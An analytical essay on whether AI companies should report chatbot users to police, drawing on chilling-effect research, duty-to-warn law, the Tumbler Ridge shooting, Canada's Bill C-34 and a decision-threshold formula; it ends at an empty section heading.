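Totals published by those who make or receive reports can also hide mistakes. In 2021 the CyberTipline, the American clearing house for reports of child abuse images, said it had alerted the authorities to more than 4,260 potential new child victims. That total included the sons of both fathers whom Google reported. Anyone who used it to measure success would have counted two false accusations as successes. An AI company's total of referrals could mislead in the same way.

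People who could show that an accusation was wrong have reason to stay silent. Jon Callas, a technologist at EFF, guessed that most people whom Google had wrongly flagged would never publicise it, because the accusation is so toxic. A man who has convinced the police that he never meant to kill his brother may also not want to tell a reporter about the accusation.

The Associated Press was able to obtain the records from Lawrence because schools are public bodies. Outsiders don't always succeed in getting school records, though. In March 2026, a Texas court ruled for a school district in a lawsuit over records of its AI monitoring, according to Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute v. Grapevine-Colleyville Independent School District*. Public records laws generally don't cover private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but they do cover many of the police forces that receive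 the companies' reports. A journalist could ask those forces how many reports came in and how many ended with officers finding nothing.

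## Whether fear of being reported makes people say less

A man with violent thoughts about his brother might tell a chatbot about them because he can't face telling a person. If he has read that AI companies report some users to the police, he may tell nobody. This is an example of a chilling effect, in which people say or ask less because they fear being watched or reported.

For this fear to do serious harm, people have to learn that a company may report their chats, and they have to hold back as a result. Their silence then has to prevent something helpful, such as advice that would have calmed the man down or a warning that would have protected his brother.

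No one appears to have measured whether people say less because they fear an AI company will report them. In March, Bélisle-Pipon (2026) warned in *OpenAI's safety pledges after Tumbler Ridge aren't AI regulation* that the most vulnerable users might stop disclosing their distress, and said nobody had studied whether they would seek less help. In October, Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) still described the evidence as "analogical" in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* and left the question to future surveys. The available evidence comes from research on teenagers and their doctors, on web searches after news of government surveillance, and on therapists who must warn their patients' potential victims.

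### What users know about the rules

Even a careful user would struggle to find out what gets reported. Cheon and colleagues read 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. None listed the specific facts that would lead the company to report a conversation, and none promised to tell users afterwards. OpenAI's safety notice limits referrals to imminent and credible risks to other people, but its privacy policy also lets it share data with governments to protect property. Only OpenAI said it was not sending self-harm cases to the police, so a suicidal person who reads another company's documents can't rule out that using its chatbot will lead to a police visit.

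*The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which many people thought that laws such as HIPAA, which protects medical records in the United States, covered their chats. Such laws don't cover most chatbots. People who believe they are protected have less reason to hold back, so their openness doesn't show how they would behave if they knew the rules.

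Other users are suspicious without knowing any details. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 300 American ChatGPT users how far they agreed that their chats would stay private. The average answer was 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 was neutral. These users may have been thinking more of advertisers or hackers than of the police, but one of Kwesi and colleagues' participants wrote that being too honest about one's struggles "could lead to the police showing up at your house."

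### Teenagers and their doctors

In the closest experiment, Ford and colleagues (1997) played recordings of a doctor's appointment to 562 pupils at three suburban high schools in California (*Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information*). Each pupil heard one of three versions, chosen at random. The doctor promised complete confidentiality in one, promised confidentiality with exceptions in another, and didn't mention confidentiality in the third. The pupils then answered an anonymous questionnaire about how they would behave with that doctor.

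| What the doctor said about secrecy | Pupils who would return to this doctor |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% (93 of 175) |
| Secrecy with exceptions | 62% (122 of 196) |
| Complete secrecy | 72% (137 of 190) |

Promises of either kind also raised the share willing to discuss sex, drugs or mental health, from 39% to 46.5%.

An AI company that reports only emergencies, and tells its users so, resembles the doctor who promised secrecy but explained the exceptions. That doctor did ten percentage points worse than the one who promised complete secrecy, but nine points better than the one who said nothing. With groups of this size, the nine-point gap could be due to chance. If it is real, a company might keep more users' confidence by explaining when it calls the police than by leaving them to guess.

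The pupils were imagining a visit, so some who said they wouldn't return might have done so if they were ill. They probably worried more about their parents than about the police. In *Confidentiality in health care* (1993), a survey of 1,295 high school students in Massachusetts, 25% said they would go without care in some situations if their parents might find out. Teenagers may fear a parent learning about a pregnancy scare at least as much as a visit from the police, but the two threats are different.

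Cheon and colleagues cite a 2019 study indicating that fear of coercive intervention can lead people to hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians who could help them.

### Searches after the Snowden revelations

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed how extensively the US National Security Agency collected people's internet data. This let researchers observe what people do when they learn they may be watched, rather than what they say they would do.

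In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2014), Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker compared Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries before and after Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. They reported that searches fell for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found a similar fall in visits to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive subjects. In a later survey by Penney, most respondents expected to search more cautiously if they knew that the government was watching what people did online.

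These studies show that publicity about surveillance can change behaviour even when almost nobody faces any consequences. How much of the fall came from fear is less certain, because interest in a subject such as terrorism also rises and falls with the news. Searching also differs from confiding. Someone who is merely curious about a bomb loses little by skipping the search. The man awake at two in the morning has a stronger need to talk, which might make him harder to deter, but what he would write is also far more incriminating than a visit to an encyclopedia.

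### Why chatbot users keep talking

Chatbot users disclose a great deal despite their suspicions. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Yet 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT, and about 27% had used it for mental health support.

Tran and colleagues also examined when users accept a company sharing their chats. Each of the 300 participants read 30 short scenarios that randomly varied who received the chats, for what purpose and with what safeguards. Asking for consent beforehand, making the chats anonymous and removing personal details each made a difference to whether participants accepted the sharing. A police referral can have none of these safeguards because the police need to know who the user is.

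The differences were modest, however. By the paper's estimates, sharing with all three safeguards would score about 41 out of 100 for appropriateness and sharing with none about 34, so users disapproved either way. The recipient had no detectable effect, and the average score for a government agency was within about two points of the score for a hospital. Giving "fighting terrorism" as the purpose didn't raise scores either. But no scenario described someone who seemed about to kill a particular person, and users who object to handing over their chats to fight terrorism in general might still accept a report that could save that person's life.

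Kwesi and colleagues studied 354 Americans who use chatbots for emotional support at least once a month, and so have more to lose. Each participant rated four of nine privacy controls. The options to delete conversations and to delete the whole account did most to make people willing to confide. Of those who rated the option to delete conversations, 46% had already used it to remove emotional ones. Deleting a chat can keep a spouse from reading it, but it can't undo a report that the company has already sent to the police.

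A privacy control can also make people aware of a danger. The option to keep chats out of AI training scored lowest for making people feel protected, partly because many hadn't considered that a company might train on what they wrote. A notice about police referrals could have the same effect on users who had never thought their chats might be passed to the police. That would counteract the benefit that explanation had in the experiment with doctors, and nobody has tested which effect is stronger for chatbots.

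In a study by Kwesi and colleagues, about one in six participants believed that no control could really protect them, yet they all still used chatbots for support. This is evidence that distrust doesn't always stop people from talking. But the researchers recruited only regular users, so the study left out anyone who already avoided chatbots out of fear.

A sympathetic reply can outweigh caution. In interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), almost all participants said they shared more when a chatbot seemed to understand them, and most did nothing to protect their privacy in such conversations. A few typed because they thought they might get carried away and reveal too much if they spoke.

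ChatGPT's weekly users also grew by almost a third between February and September 2026. OpenAI had said publicly by August 2025 that it might report threats against others to the police, and the Tumbler Ridge case made news around the world in February 2026. This growth would be surprising if referrals to the police had frightened large numbers of people away from chatbots altogether.

But a count of users can't show what they have stopped saying. If a million people stopped mentioning violent thoughts to ChatGPT, the count would barely change, because they would be fewer than one in a thousand of its users and most would probably still use it for recipes and spreadsheets. The September total also predates the arrest in Florida and the police visit in South Korea, which may have made more users aware that a chat can bring police to their home.

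### What silence would cost

Some people tell chatbots about serious problems. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) reports on chats that users of companion chatbots donated to researchers. Among the conversations in which people disclosed most about themselves, 60.8% involved emotional distress, 18.0% suicidal thoughts and 17.5% substance use. If fear of being reported stopped people from having these conversations, some would lose a source of comfort, and a few would not be prompted to call a helpline.

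The effect on safety depends on who stops talking. In the earlier example of 10 million conversations, 100 of them dangerous, the company made about 58 correct reports and 50 false ones. Suppose that fear stops one in ten of the conversations that sound violent, whether or not the writer is dangerous. The company would then make about six fewer correct reports and five fewer false ones. But the detector had also wrongly flagged about 100,000 harmless conversations, many of which may have been from people venting or working on a story, and about 10,000 of those would no longer happen.

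More warnings would be lost if dangerous people were quicker than other users to stop talking. Someone planning an attack has more reason than a novelist to learn the rules, and can move to a model on his own computer, where no company reads the chats. But a man in a rage may not think about the rules at all. Nobody can say whether publicity about referrals prevents many warnings or very few without knowing which of these two is more typical.

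### The laws that followed Tarasoff

Therapists have faced this problem for half a century. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, told his psychologist that he wanted to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist had the police detain him, but they soon let him go, and a supervisor decided against holding him further. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar, who had stopped going to therapy, later killed her.

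Her parents sued. In 1974, the Supreme Court of California ruled that therapists have a duty to warn people whom their patients endanger. In 1976, it broadened this into a duty to use reasonable care to protect them. As *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* explains, a therapist could do this by warning the victim, hospitalizing the patient or notifying the authorities, depending on the case. Most other states then adopted their own rules. Some required therapists to act, while others only allowed them to break confidentiality.

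Critics predicted that patients would hide violent thoughts or avoid therapy, so that a law meant to prevent killings would cause some. The economist Griffin Edwards tested this prediction in a doctoral thesis and then in a journal article. Edwards (2011), in *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, used homicide rates for each state from 1981 to 2003 and a model that, in simplified form, is

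ln h = αm + βd + γX + s + y + e

Here h is the homicide rate in one state in one year. The variable m is 1 if the state required therapists to warn and 0 if it didn't, and d is 1 if the state allowed but didn't require them to. X stands for other influences on crime, such as unemployment, police spending and signs of cocaine use. The term s covers lasting differences between states, y covers changes that affected the whole country in a given year, and e is what the model doesn't explain. Edwards also let each state have its own long-term trend.

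An earlier version of the paper estimated that laws requiring therapists to give a warning raised homicide rates by about 5%. The published version, *Doing Their Duty* (2014), puts the increase at 0.4 killings a year for every 100,000 people. If that were right, the laws would have caused far more deaths than the therapists' warnings prevented.

Several checks support the result. Therapists only have to warn victims they can identify, so the effect should be larger when the analysis leaves out killings by strangers, and it rose by about seven percentage points. The laws should have little effect on manslaughter, which patients don't plan in advance, and Edwards found almost none. The laws also didn't predict car theft, larceny or robbery more often than chance would. Laws made by courts had similar effects to those passed by legislatures, which counts against the idea that politicians passed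 them in response to rising crime.

The size of the effect is still hard to believe. Edwards cites a British estimate that people who had recently been in contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides. If the same were true in the United States, killings by such people would have had to rise by half to increase the total by 5%. Edwards argues that the affected group is larger, because it also includes people who would have sought treatment if the law hadn't put them off. Even so, the laws would have needed a very strong effect on a fairly small group.

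The timing of the laws is another weakness. Many states adopted them between 1985 and 1991, when the crack trade was driving up killings in some cities and not in others. Edwards had no consistent measure of cocaine use for the whole period, so combined arrests for some years with drug deaths for others. Econometricians have since shown that models of this kind can give misleading results when states adopt a law in different years and its effect changes over time. No one else appears to have published a replication of the homicide result or a reply to it.

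Edwards also didn't test why killings rose. Patients may have kept quiet, or therapists may have refused to treat people who seemed dangerous. In surveys of therapists that Edwards cites, 25% reported in 1978 that patients had become more reluctant to discuss violence, and 60% reported in 1993 that patients were at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive matters. But Edwards points out that therapists had an interest in criticising a law that exposed them to lawsuits. If killings rose because therapists turned patients away, the closest equivalent for a chatbot would be a company banning anyone who mentions violence, rather than users censoring themselves.

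A companion study, *Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide* (2013), found about 9% more teenage suicides in states with such laws but no increase among adults. Edwards takes teenage suicides to reflect what happens between patient and therapist, and adult suicides to reflect how mental health services work in general. But it isn't obvious why losing trust in therapists would harm teenagers and not adults. The result for adults makes a general chilling effect somewhat less likely.

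The homicide finding applies least well to the rules that AI companies now follow in the United States. As Cheon and colleagues note, federal law allows companies to report emergencies but doesn't require it, so they are more like therapists who may warn but don't have to. Edwards found that laws of that kind had no significant effect on homicides. That isn't strong evidence that voluntary reports are harmless, because Edwards lists only six states that adopted such a law during the study period. The homicide finding would matter more if lawmakers required AI companies to report, as some people propose.

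Losing a therapist is probably also worse than losing a chatbot. Therapists are trained to treat violent patients and can see them every week for years. Nobody has shown that talking to a chatbot makes people less violent, so it isn't clear how many killings would follow if they stopped talking to one.

### Being refused or lectured

A refusal can put people off without making them afraid of the police. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people each rated eight exchanges with a chatbot. Participants imagined making a request with a particular motive, such as asking for classic jokes either for a light-hearted book or to adapt into insults. The chatbot then answered in full, refused flatly, refused with a reason, offered safer information, or gave a vague, general answer without saying it was refusing.

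People liked full answers best, even when they were playing someone with a bad motive. Flat refusals scored lowest on helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again. Vague answers lowered the positive ratings less than half as much as flat refusals. Giving a reason helped a little, mainly by making the chatbot seem more open about its decision. The imagined motive barely affected the ratings, which depended much more on whether the chatbot did what the person had expected.

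Vague answers may have done well partly because people didn't notice that the chatbot was withholding anything. A user who discovers this later could trust it less than if it had refused openly, but the participants saw only one reply to each request. Zheng and colleagues also didn't design any of the replies to accuse the user, so their results show that a bare "I can't answer that" annoys people, but not how much worse "I won't help you hurt anyone" would be.

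Lectures from a chatbot can annoy people too. In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), chatbots tried to persuade people who had posted toxic comments to be more civil. Appeals to social norms and stories led some to reflect, but often came across as condescending. One participant asked, "The actual purpose of this bot is to piss me off, right?" These people had broken a forum's norms and may have expected a scolding. A screenwriter who has done nothing wrong might resent the same lecture more, or might laugh at it.

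Explanations seem to help more when someone has lost a post than when a chatbot has refused a request. In *"Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?"* (2019), Shagun Jhaver and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users whose posts moderators had removed. Those who received an explanation were more likely to think the removal was fair and to say they would post again. The explanation may not have been the cause, since moderators who explain their decisions may also make better ones. A harmless user who reads an explanation for a violence ban also learns that the company thinks he may be violent, and most explanations for removed posts don't imply that.

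## The case for reporting more users, and the replies

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier over violent messages but had not told the police. Many Canadians asked whether a report could have saved the victims, and whether the law should require AI companies to make such reports.

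### From the ban to the letter

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged her account, and staff reviewed it to decide whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* cites a Wall Street Journal report that her messages referred to gun violence and that employees discussed alerting the Canadian police. They decided against it, and OpenAI closed the account for misusing its models "in furtherance of violent activities."

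OpenAI's rule was to report users who posed an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, later wrote to the Canadian government that its reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning." In June, the killings were still eight months away, and nobody has publicly shown that the user had begun to plan them by then. The reviewers may have applied the rule correctly and still left a future killer unreported.

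On the day of the attack, she killed her mother and brother at home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before shooting herself, according to *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026). After her name became public, OpenAI found that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. It gave that account to the police.

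Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's senior staff to Ottawa on February 24. Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, said afterwards that "internal review alone is not sufficient when public safety is at stake." The justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened to change the law if OpenAI didn't change its practice.

O'Leary's letter to Solomon, dated two days later, described looser criteria for referrals. OpenAI can now report a user when there may be a risk of imminent violence, even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the banned account under these criteria if it discovered the account today. She also promised the Canadian police a direct contact at OpenAI, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds at which software flags possible violence.

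OpenAI may have missed a second chance to report the attacker. O'Leary wrote that the company had started refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago," which would be before the shooting. But OpenAI agreed to re-examine past cases under the new criteria only after the shooting. If it had rechecked its old bans as soon as it loosened the criteria, it might have called the police before February. O'Leary didn't give the date of the change, so there may not have been time.

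### What the police already knew

The law professor Robert Diab points out in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that the police knew the attacker well. Officers had made several mental-health calls to her home, and she had been hospitalized against her will more than once. The police had also seized guns from the household, but the lawful owner, who was not the attacker, petitioned to get them back.

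Diab, writing for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, concludes that the people closest to her already understood much more about the danger than OpenAI could. He suspects that mental-health care and crisis services failed her town more than AI regulation did.

The same facts can also support reporting. The police knew about the guns and the hospital stays, but nothing public suggests that they knew about the chats. With a report, they would have known that someone from a home with guns was also writing about gun violence. Depending on when the report arrived, they might have opposed returning the guns or visited her again.

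The chats aren't public, so it is hard to judge how much the report would have added. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said in September that OpenAI had refused to share them with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). OpenAI is also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting, according to the Canadian Press story *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

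### A report that led to a conviction

In March 2026, a month after the shooting, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida wrote to ChatGPT about his former girlfriend, "I'm gonna kill her by the end of this month" (quoted in Berrien, *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats*).

The fullest account is a South Korean news story by 박 (2026), *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*. The man noted down the woman's hobbies and the places she often went. He described a plan to wait for her in the car park of a sports centre, shoot her if she rejected him, and then kill himself. He also claimed to have bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, and to have sent her pictures of guns. OpenAI reviewed the chats and told the FBI, which passed the information to investigators in Florida.

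His lawyer later said that he owned no guns. If so, he had invented the most alarming part of the story, and a reviewer could not have known this from the chats. But he had also called and texted the woman repeatedly, according to Asiae's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*, so the police did not have to rely on the chats alone. He pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking and making written threats to kill. Under a plea deal, he received eight years of probation and two years of electronic monitoring, and avoided prison and a felony record.

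The guilty plea shows that the man OpenAI reported was harassing a real woman, so OpenAI did not accuse a harmless person, though the plea doesn't establish that he would have killed her. This appears to be the South Palm Beach case that OpenAI cited in October when it announced its 200 referrals for the third quarter. He wrote the messages in March and had been sentenced by mid-August, so OpenAI probably reported him before that quarter began.

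### Attackers who confide in chatbots

Supporters of more reporting argue that some attackers reveal their plans to chatbots, that companies can recognise these users, and that the police can act usefully on a report. They also argue that a wrongful report does much less harm than a missed attack, so a company should report people even when it is quite unsure about them.

The Florida analyst supports the claim that some people reveal violent plans. The man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in 2025 may be another example. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, citing an initial review of the chat logs, says the man asked ChatGPT which gun and ammunition to use and when he would find the most people on campus, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). The man has pleaded not guilty.

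These cases became public because of an attack or an arrest, so they can't show what share of attackers talk to chatbots first. A sceptic could add that more reporting would lead attackers to keep quiet, much as critics feared patients would when courts made therapists warn potential victims. The Florida analyst is some evidence against this, because he typed out his plan a month after Tumbler Ridge, when OpenAI's policy on reporting threats was already public.

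### Recognising danger without hindsight

Diab mainly objects that a company sees only fragments of language. Professionals who assess threats consider a person's intentions and ability to carry them out, along with their psychiatric history, criminal record and access to weapons, and they still often struggle to judge the danger. A company usually has almost none of this information. Attackers are also so rare that most of its alarms can be false even if its software is good.

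Supporters of reporting can reply that OpenAI did recognise the Tumbler Ridge attacker. Its software picked her account out of hundreds of millions, and its staff took her messages seriously enough to discuss calling the police. On this view, OpenAI set its threshold for reporting too high.

The reply is weaker than it sounds, since we know about her account only because of what she did later. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the internet law scholar Michael Geist accepts that a report would have been better in hindsight, but argues that people should judge OpenAI by its process and whether it followed its rules. He told BetaKit that its approach "sounds quite reasonable," although he had not seen the chats either.

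How much hindsight distorts the case depends on how many other accounts looked like hers. If OpenAI's reviewers saw ten equally worrying accounts that year, reporting all ten to catch one killer would seem an easy choice. If they saw 10,000, reporting them all would have sent the police to 9,999 other people, most of whom might never have hurt anyone. OpenAI hasn't published the number, but its promised review of past cases could show how many other banned users meet the new criteria.

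O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would refer the account today has the same weakness. The company reached that conclusion after it knew about the killings, when it would have been very hard for anyone there to decide otherwise. Reviewers who see a similar account won't know whether the user will go on to kill anyone.

Geist's test also has a problem when reviewers faithfully follow a bad process. If OpenAI's old criteria required signs of a target, a method and a time, they could have missed many attackers. The company could then be at fault for the criteria, even if its reviewers applied them correctly.

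### What the police can do with a report

British Columbia has made the boldest claim about what a report could achieve. In September it sued OpenAI in California, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP [Canada's national police] could have prevented the tragedy" (quoted in Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*).

The claim that a report could have changed the outcome is easier to defend than the claim that it would have. Officers had already intervened in her life several times, and the guns were a known problem. Nobody can know what a visit in June 2025 would have changed. It might have ended with another hospital stay and no lasting change by February, or it might have led to closer supervision or a warning to the school.

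A better argument for reporting than the claim about one telephone call is that a company doesn't have to decide by itself whether a threat is real. It can pass what it knows to the police, who may know more about the user. In most cases the name will match nothing in police records, but an ambiguous chat becomes much more worrying when the name matches records of a seized gun and a series of crisis calls. Diab's observation that the police had the context OpenAI lacked is therefore also a reason to combine what the two know.

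But under this approach, the police would have to identify and check every reported user to find the few with a worrying record. People with a history of mental illness would also get more visits than others who wrote the same words, even though most people with such a history are not violent.

Police workload limits how much reporting can increase. Diab warns that a legal duty to report would send the police large numbers of ambiguous reports when they are already struggling with cybercrime and digital evidence. At OpenAI's present rate, the burden is small. If each of its roughly 200 quarterly referrals took ten hours of police time, they would keep about four officers busy worldwide. If a legal duty multiplied the reports by 100, OpenAI's users alone would require about 400 officers. Both the ten hours and the hundredfold increase are guesses, but they illustrate why the threshold for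 reporting matters more than whether companies report at all.

Some commentators propose an independent agency, staffed by trained threat assessors, to sort the reports before the police see them. Canadian banks already report suspicious transactions to a similar agency, which decides what to pass on. Diab thinks this could reduce over-reporting and clarify who is accountable. It would still depend on companies scanning everyone's conversations, and the assessors would start with the same fragments of conversation as the companies. They could do better than the companies only if they had access to police or health records, which would raise a further privacy problem.

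### The harm of a wrongful report

Almost everyone would accept a needless police visit to prevent a murder. The claim that a wrongful report does less harm than an attack is clearly true if we compare one ordinary report with one fatal attack.

A policy of reporting more people doesn't offer that exchange, because it produces many wrongful reports for each attack it might prevent, and some of the correct reports will prevent nothing. People who are wrongly reported can also lose more than an afternoon. The Florida analyst reportedly lost his job at an investment bank after his arrest but before he pleaded guilty, so an innocent man in his position could have lost his job too. OpenAI told BetaKit that "overenforcement" can distress young people and their families and raise privacy concerns. The company had an interest in defending its decision not to call the police, but schools' experience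 with monitoring software supports its point.

A company can also reduce danger without accusing anyone. In October OpenAI announced limits on what ChatGPT tells users about past mass attacks, including the weapons the attackers used and how they got them. Bot Mutiny reported that the limits apply regardless of a user's age or reason for asking. Historians and novelists will lose some useful answers, but police won't come to their homes over a question. Such limits would do little to stop someone who already has a gun and a plan, so they can replace only some reports.

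### How lawsuits and penalties push companies to report

By September, OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, faced 37 claims over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. Families of victims brought the first seven, and school staff and students brought the other 30. In Florida, Uthmeier has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) reports that state prosecutors subpoenaed material on how the company trains its models to handle users' threats, and that Uthmeier was considering whether the company itself could be criminally liable.

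A company that looks at these cases will see how expensive it can be not to report a user. A needless report rarely costs the company as much, since the person reported may be too embarrassed to complain. Diab expects that a legal duty to report would make this imbalance worse, because a company could avoid punishment by reporting anything doubtful.

Supporters of a duty to report can point out that Canadian law already requires doctors to report suspected child abuse, banks to report suspicious transactions and internet providers to report child abuse images. Diab replies that AI companies would have to predict what someone will do, with much less information. The difference is clearest for images, because a reviewer can see the illegal material. It is less clear for doctors, who also act on suspicion, though they can examine the child and ask questions.

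Lawmakers could reduce over-reporting by writing a narrow duty, such as one that covered only users who say they will soon kill a particular person. Companies would then have less reason to report vague anger. But OpenAI says it found no credible and imminent planning in the Tumbler Ridge account, so a duty this narrow might not have covered the case that prompted calls for a reporting duty. A duty broad enough to cover that user would also cover many people who only write about violence.

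### Who wants what

British Columbia has gone furthest in support of more reporting. Its premier, David Eby, called for national rules on when AI companies should contact the police. He also backed the new plaintiffs and blamed their lawsuits on OpenAI's "inexcusable and disgraceful" withdrawal from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

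Diab prefers voluntary standards that governments, police and health professionals develop with the companies. Canada reached an agreement with OpenAI in March, and he wants it to negotiate similar ones with other AI providers. Such standards could draw on expertise the companies lack, but a company could abandon them when they became inconvenient.

Geist wants the law to start by requiring companies to publish their standards for escalating a case and the number of reports they make to the police each year. If those standards proved too strict, the government could develop uniform ones. He opposes lowering the threshold for reports, and fears that a reporting duty for chatbots would spread to email and stored documents, and so to nearly everything people write. He told BetaKit that people would hesitate to have Google "actively monitor emails and report on them," and that he saw no significant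 difference between that and monitoring chats.

The comparison with email is only partly convincing. An email provider carries a message to someone else, while a chatbot answers it and may give advice about guns. That gives an AI company more responsibility for the conversation, but it doesn't make the user's words less private, and privacy is the part of the comparison that matters most to Geist.

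Privacy and civil liberties groups are more wary of the state's role. Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, questioned how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state." The sociologist Mike Zajko told BetaKit that policies made in response to a horrific crime may not prevent the next one and may cause new harms.

### Canada's Bill C-34

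The federal government responded on June 10, 2026, with the proposed Safe Social Media Act, *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026). The bill would create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, which would have to issue guidelines on when a chatbot company "should notify" the RCMP. Despite Fraser's threat in February, the sections on chatbots don't directly require companies to report users to the police. The bill also doesn't require companies to search for harmful content on their own initiative.

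The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. That is a lower standard than OpenAI's, because it doesn't mention imminence and requires only suspicion of a risk. The Commission could still recommend reports in narrower circumstances, and it would have to consider privacy and freedom of expression.

A duty to report could also come later without a new law, because the bill obliges chatbot companies to follow any regulations about users who express an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone. That wording looks broad enough to allow a rule about notifying the police, though a court might disagree. In *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, Geist (2026) counts 50 key decisions that the bill leaves for later, 19 to be made by the cabinet and 31 by the Commission.

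If a user expresses an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone, the text already requires the chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service with a human being available. The section makes no exception for jokes or role-play, so the duty's reach would depend largely on what counts as expressing an intention. A novelist interrupted by mistake would be annoyed, but the chatbot would not have reported her to anyone as dangerous.

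Companies would also have to give the Commission their criteria for notifying the police, "if any," the number of notifications, and the name of each agency they contacted. The public would see most of this but not the circumstances of the reports. These figures would be more detailed than the single total OpenAI published in October, but the bill doesn't require companies to disclose what the police found. The chatbot sections don't require companies to tell users they have been reported, and the bill forbids social media companies to mention a police report when they notify users about flagged posts.

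Critics expect companies to report more users under Bill C-34 even without a duty to do so. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, republished by the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, argues that companies will treat the disclosure requirement as encouragement to report sensitive chats. The police could then read conversations that they would otherwise need a judge's permission to see. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on the bill's effects on constitutional rights, lists protection against unreasonable searches among the rights the bill engages, but this is not an admission that the bill violates them.

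Niki Sharma, British Columbia's attorney general, said that the online safety bill couldn't come soon enough but fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). OpenMedia, a digital rights group, asked for a more independent Commission and for companies' safety plans to protect users' rights (Schuler, *OpenMedia to CHPC*).

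The bill is not yet law. By December 5 the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The minister responsible, Marc Miller, cited Tumbler Ridge when he defended the bill before the committee, but the main disputes there were over a ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and the definition of hate speech. The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass. Even if the bill passes, guidelines on police reports may take a while. According to Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026), a Conservative MP citing the government's own estimates told the House that the regulator would probably need 12 to 18 months or more to start issuing rules or guidance.

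## How sure a company should be before it acts

Neither Bill C-34's "reasonable grounds to suspect" nor OpenAI's "imminent and credible risk" specifies how likely the danger has to be. Doctors face a similar problem when they must decide whether to treat a patient who may not be ill, and they have a formula for it.

### The decision rule

Let p be the probability that a user is dangerous, B the benefit of acting if they are, and C the harm of acting if they are not. On average, acting gains

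pB − (1 − p)C

which is positive when

p > C / (B + C)

How sure a company should be before it acts against a user depends on how much good it does by acting against a dangerous user and how much harm it does by acting against a harmless one. If the good is nine times the harm, the company should act when the chance of danger is above 10%. It would then accept up to nine false accusations for each correct one.

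*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) applies the formula to surgery for suspected ovarian cancer. It assumes that 95% of patients die or become severely ill if doctors miss a cancer, 15% if doctors treat it, and 5% if doctors operate on a harmless tumour. B is then 95 − 15 = 80 and C is 5, so the benefit of detecting one cancer equals the harm of 16 needless operations. Surgery therefore makes sense when the chance of cancer is above 5/85, or about 6%.

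The rule is harder to apply to chatbot users than in medicine, where the same patient stands to gain or lose from the decision. A police report about a user mainly benefits a possible victim, while the user bears the harm if the report is wrong. The company making the decision may also give more weight to its own legal costs than to either person's interests.

The rule also requires a real probability. If a medical model is accurate, about 30 of every 100 women it rates at 30% risk will have cancer. A violence detector's score of 0.3 doesn't guarantee that about 30 of every 100 users with that score are dangerous, and companies have too few known outcomes to check.

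### How much an action can prevent

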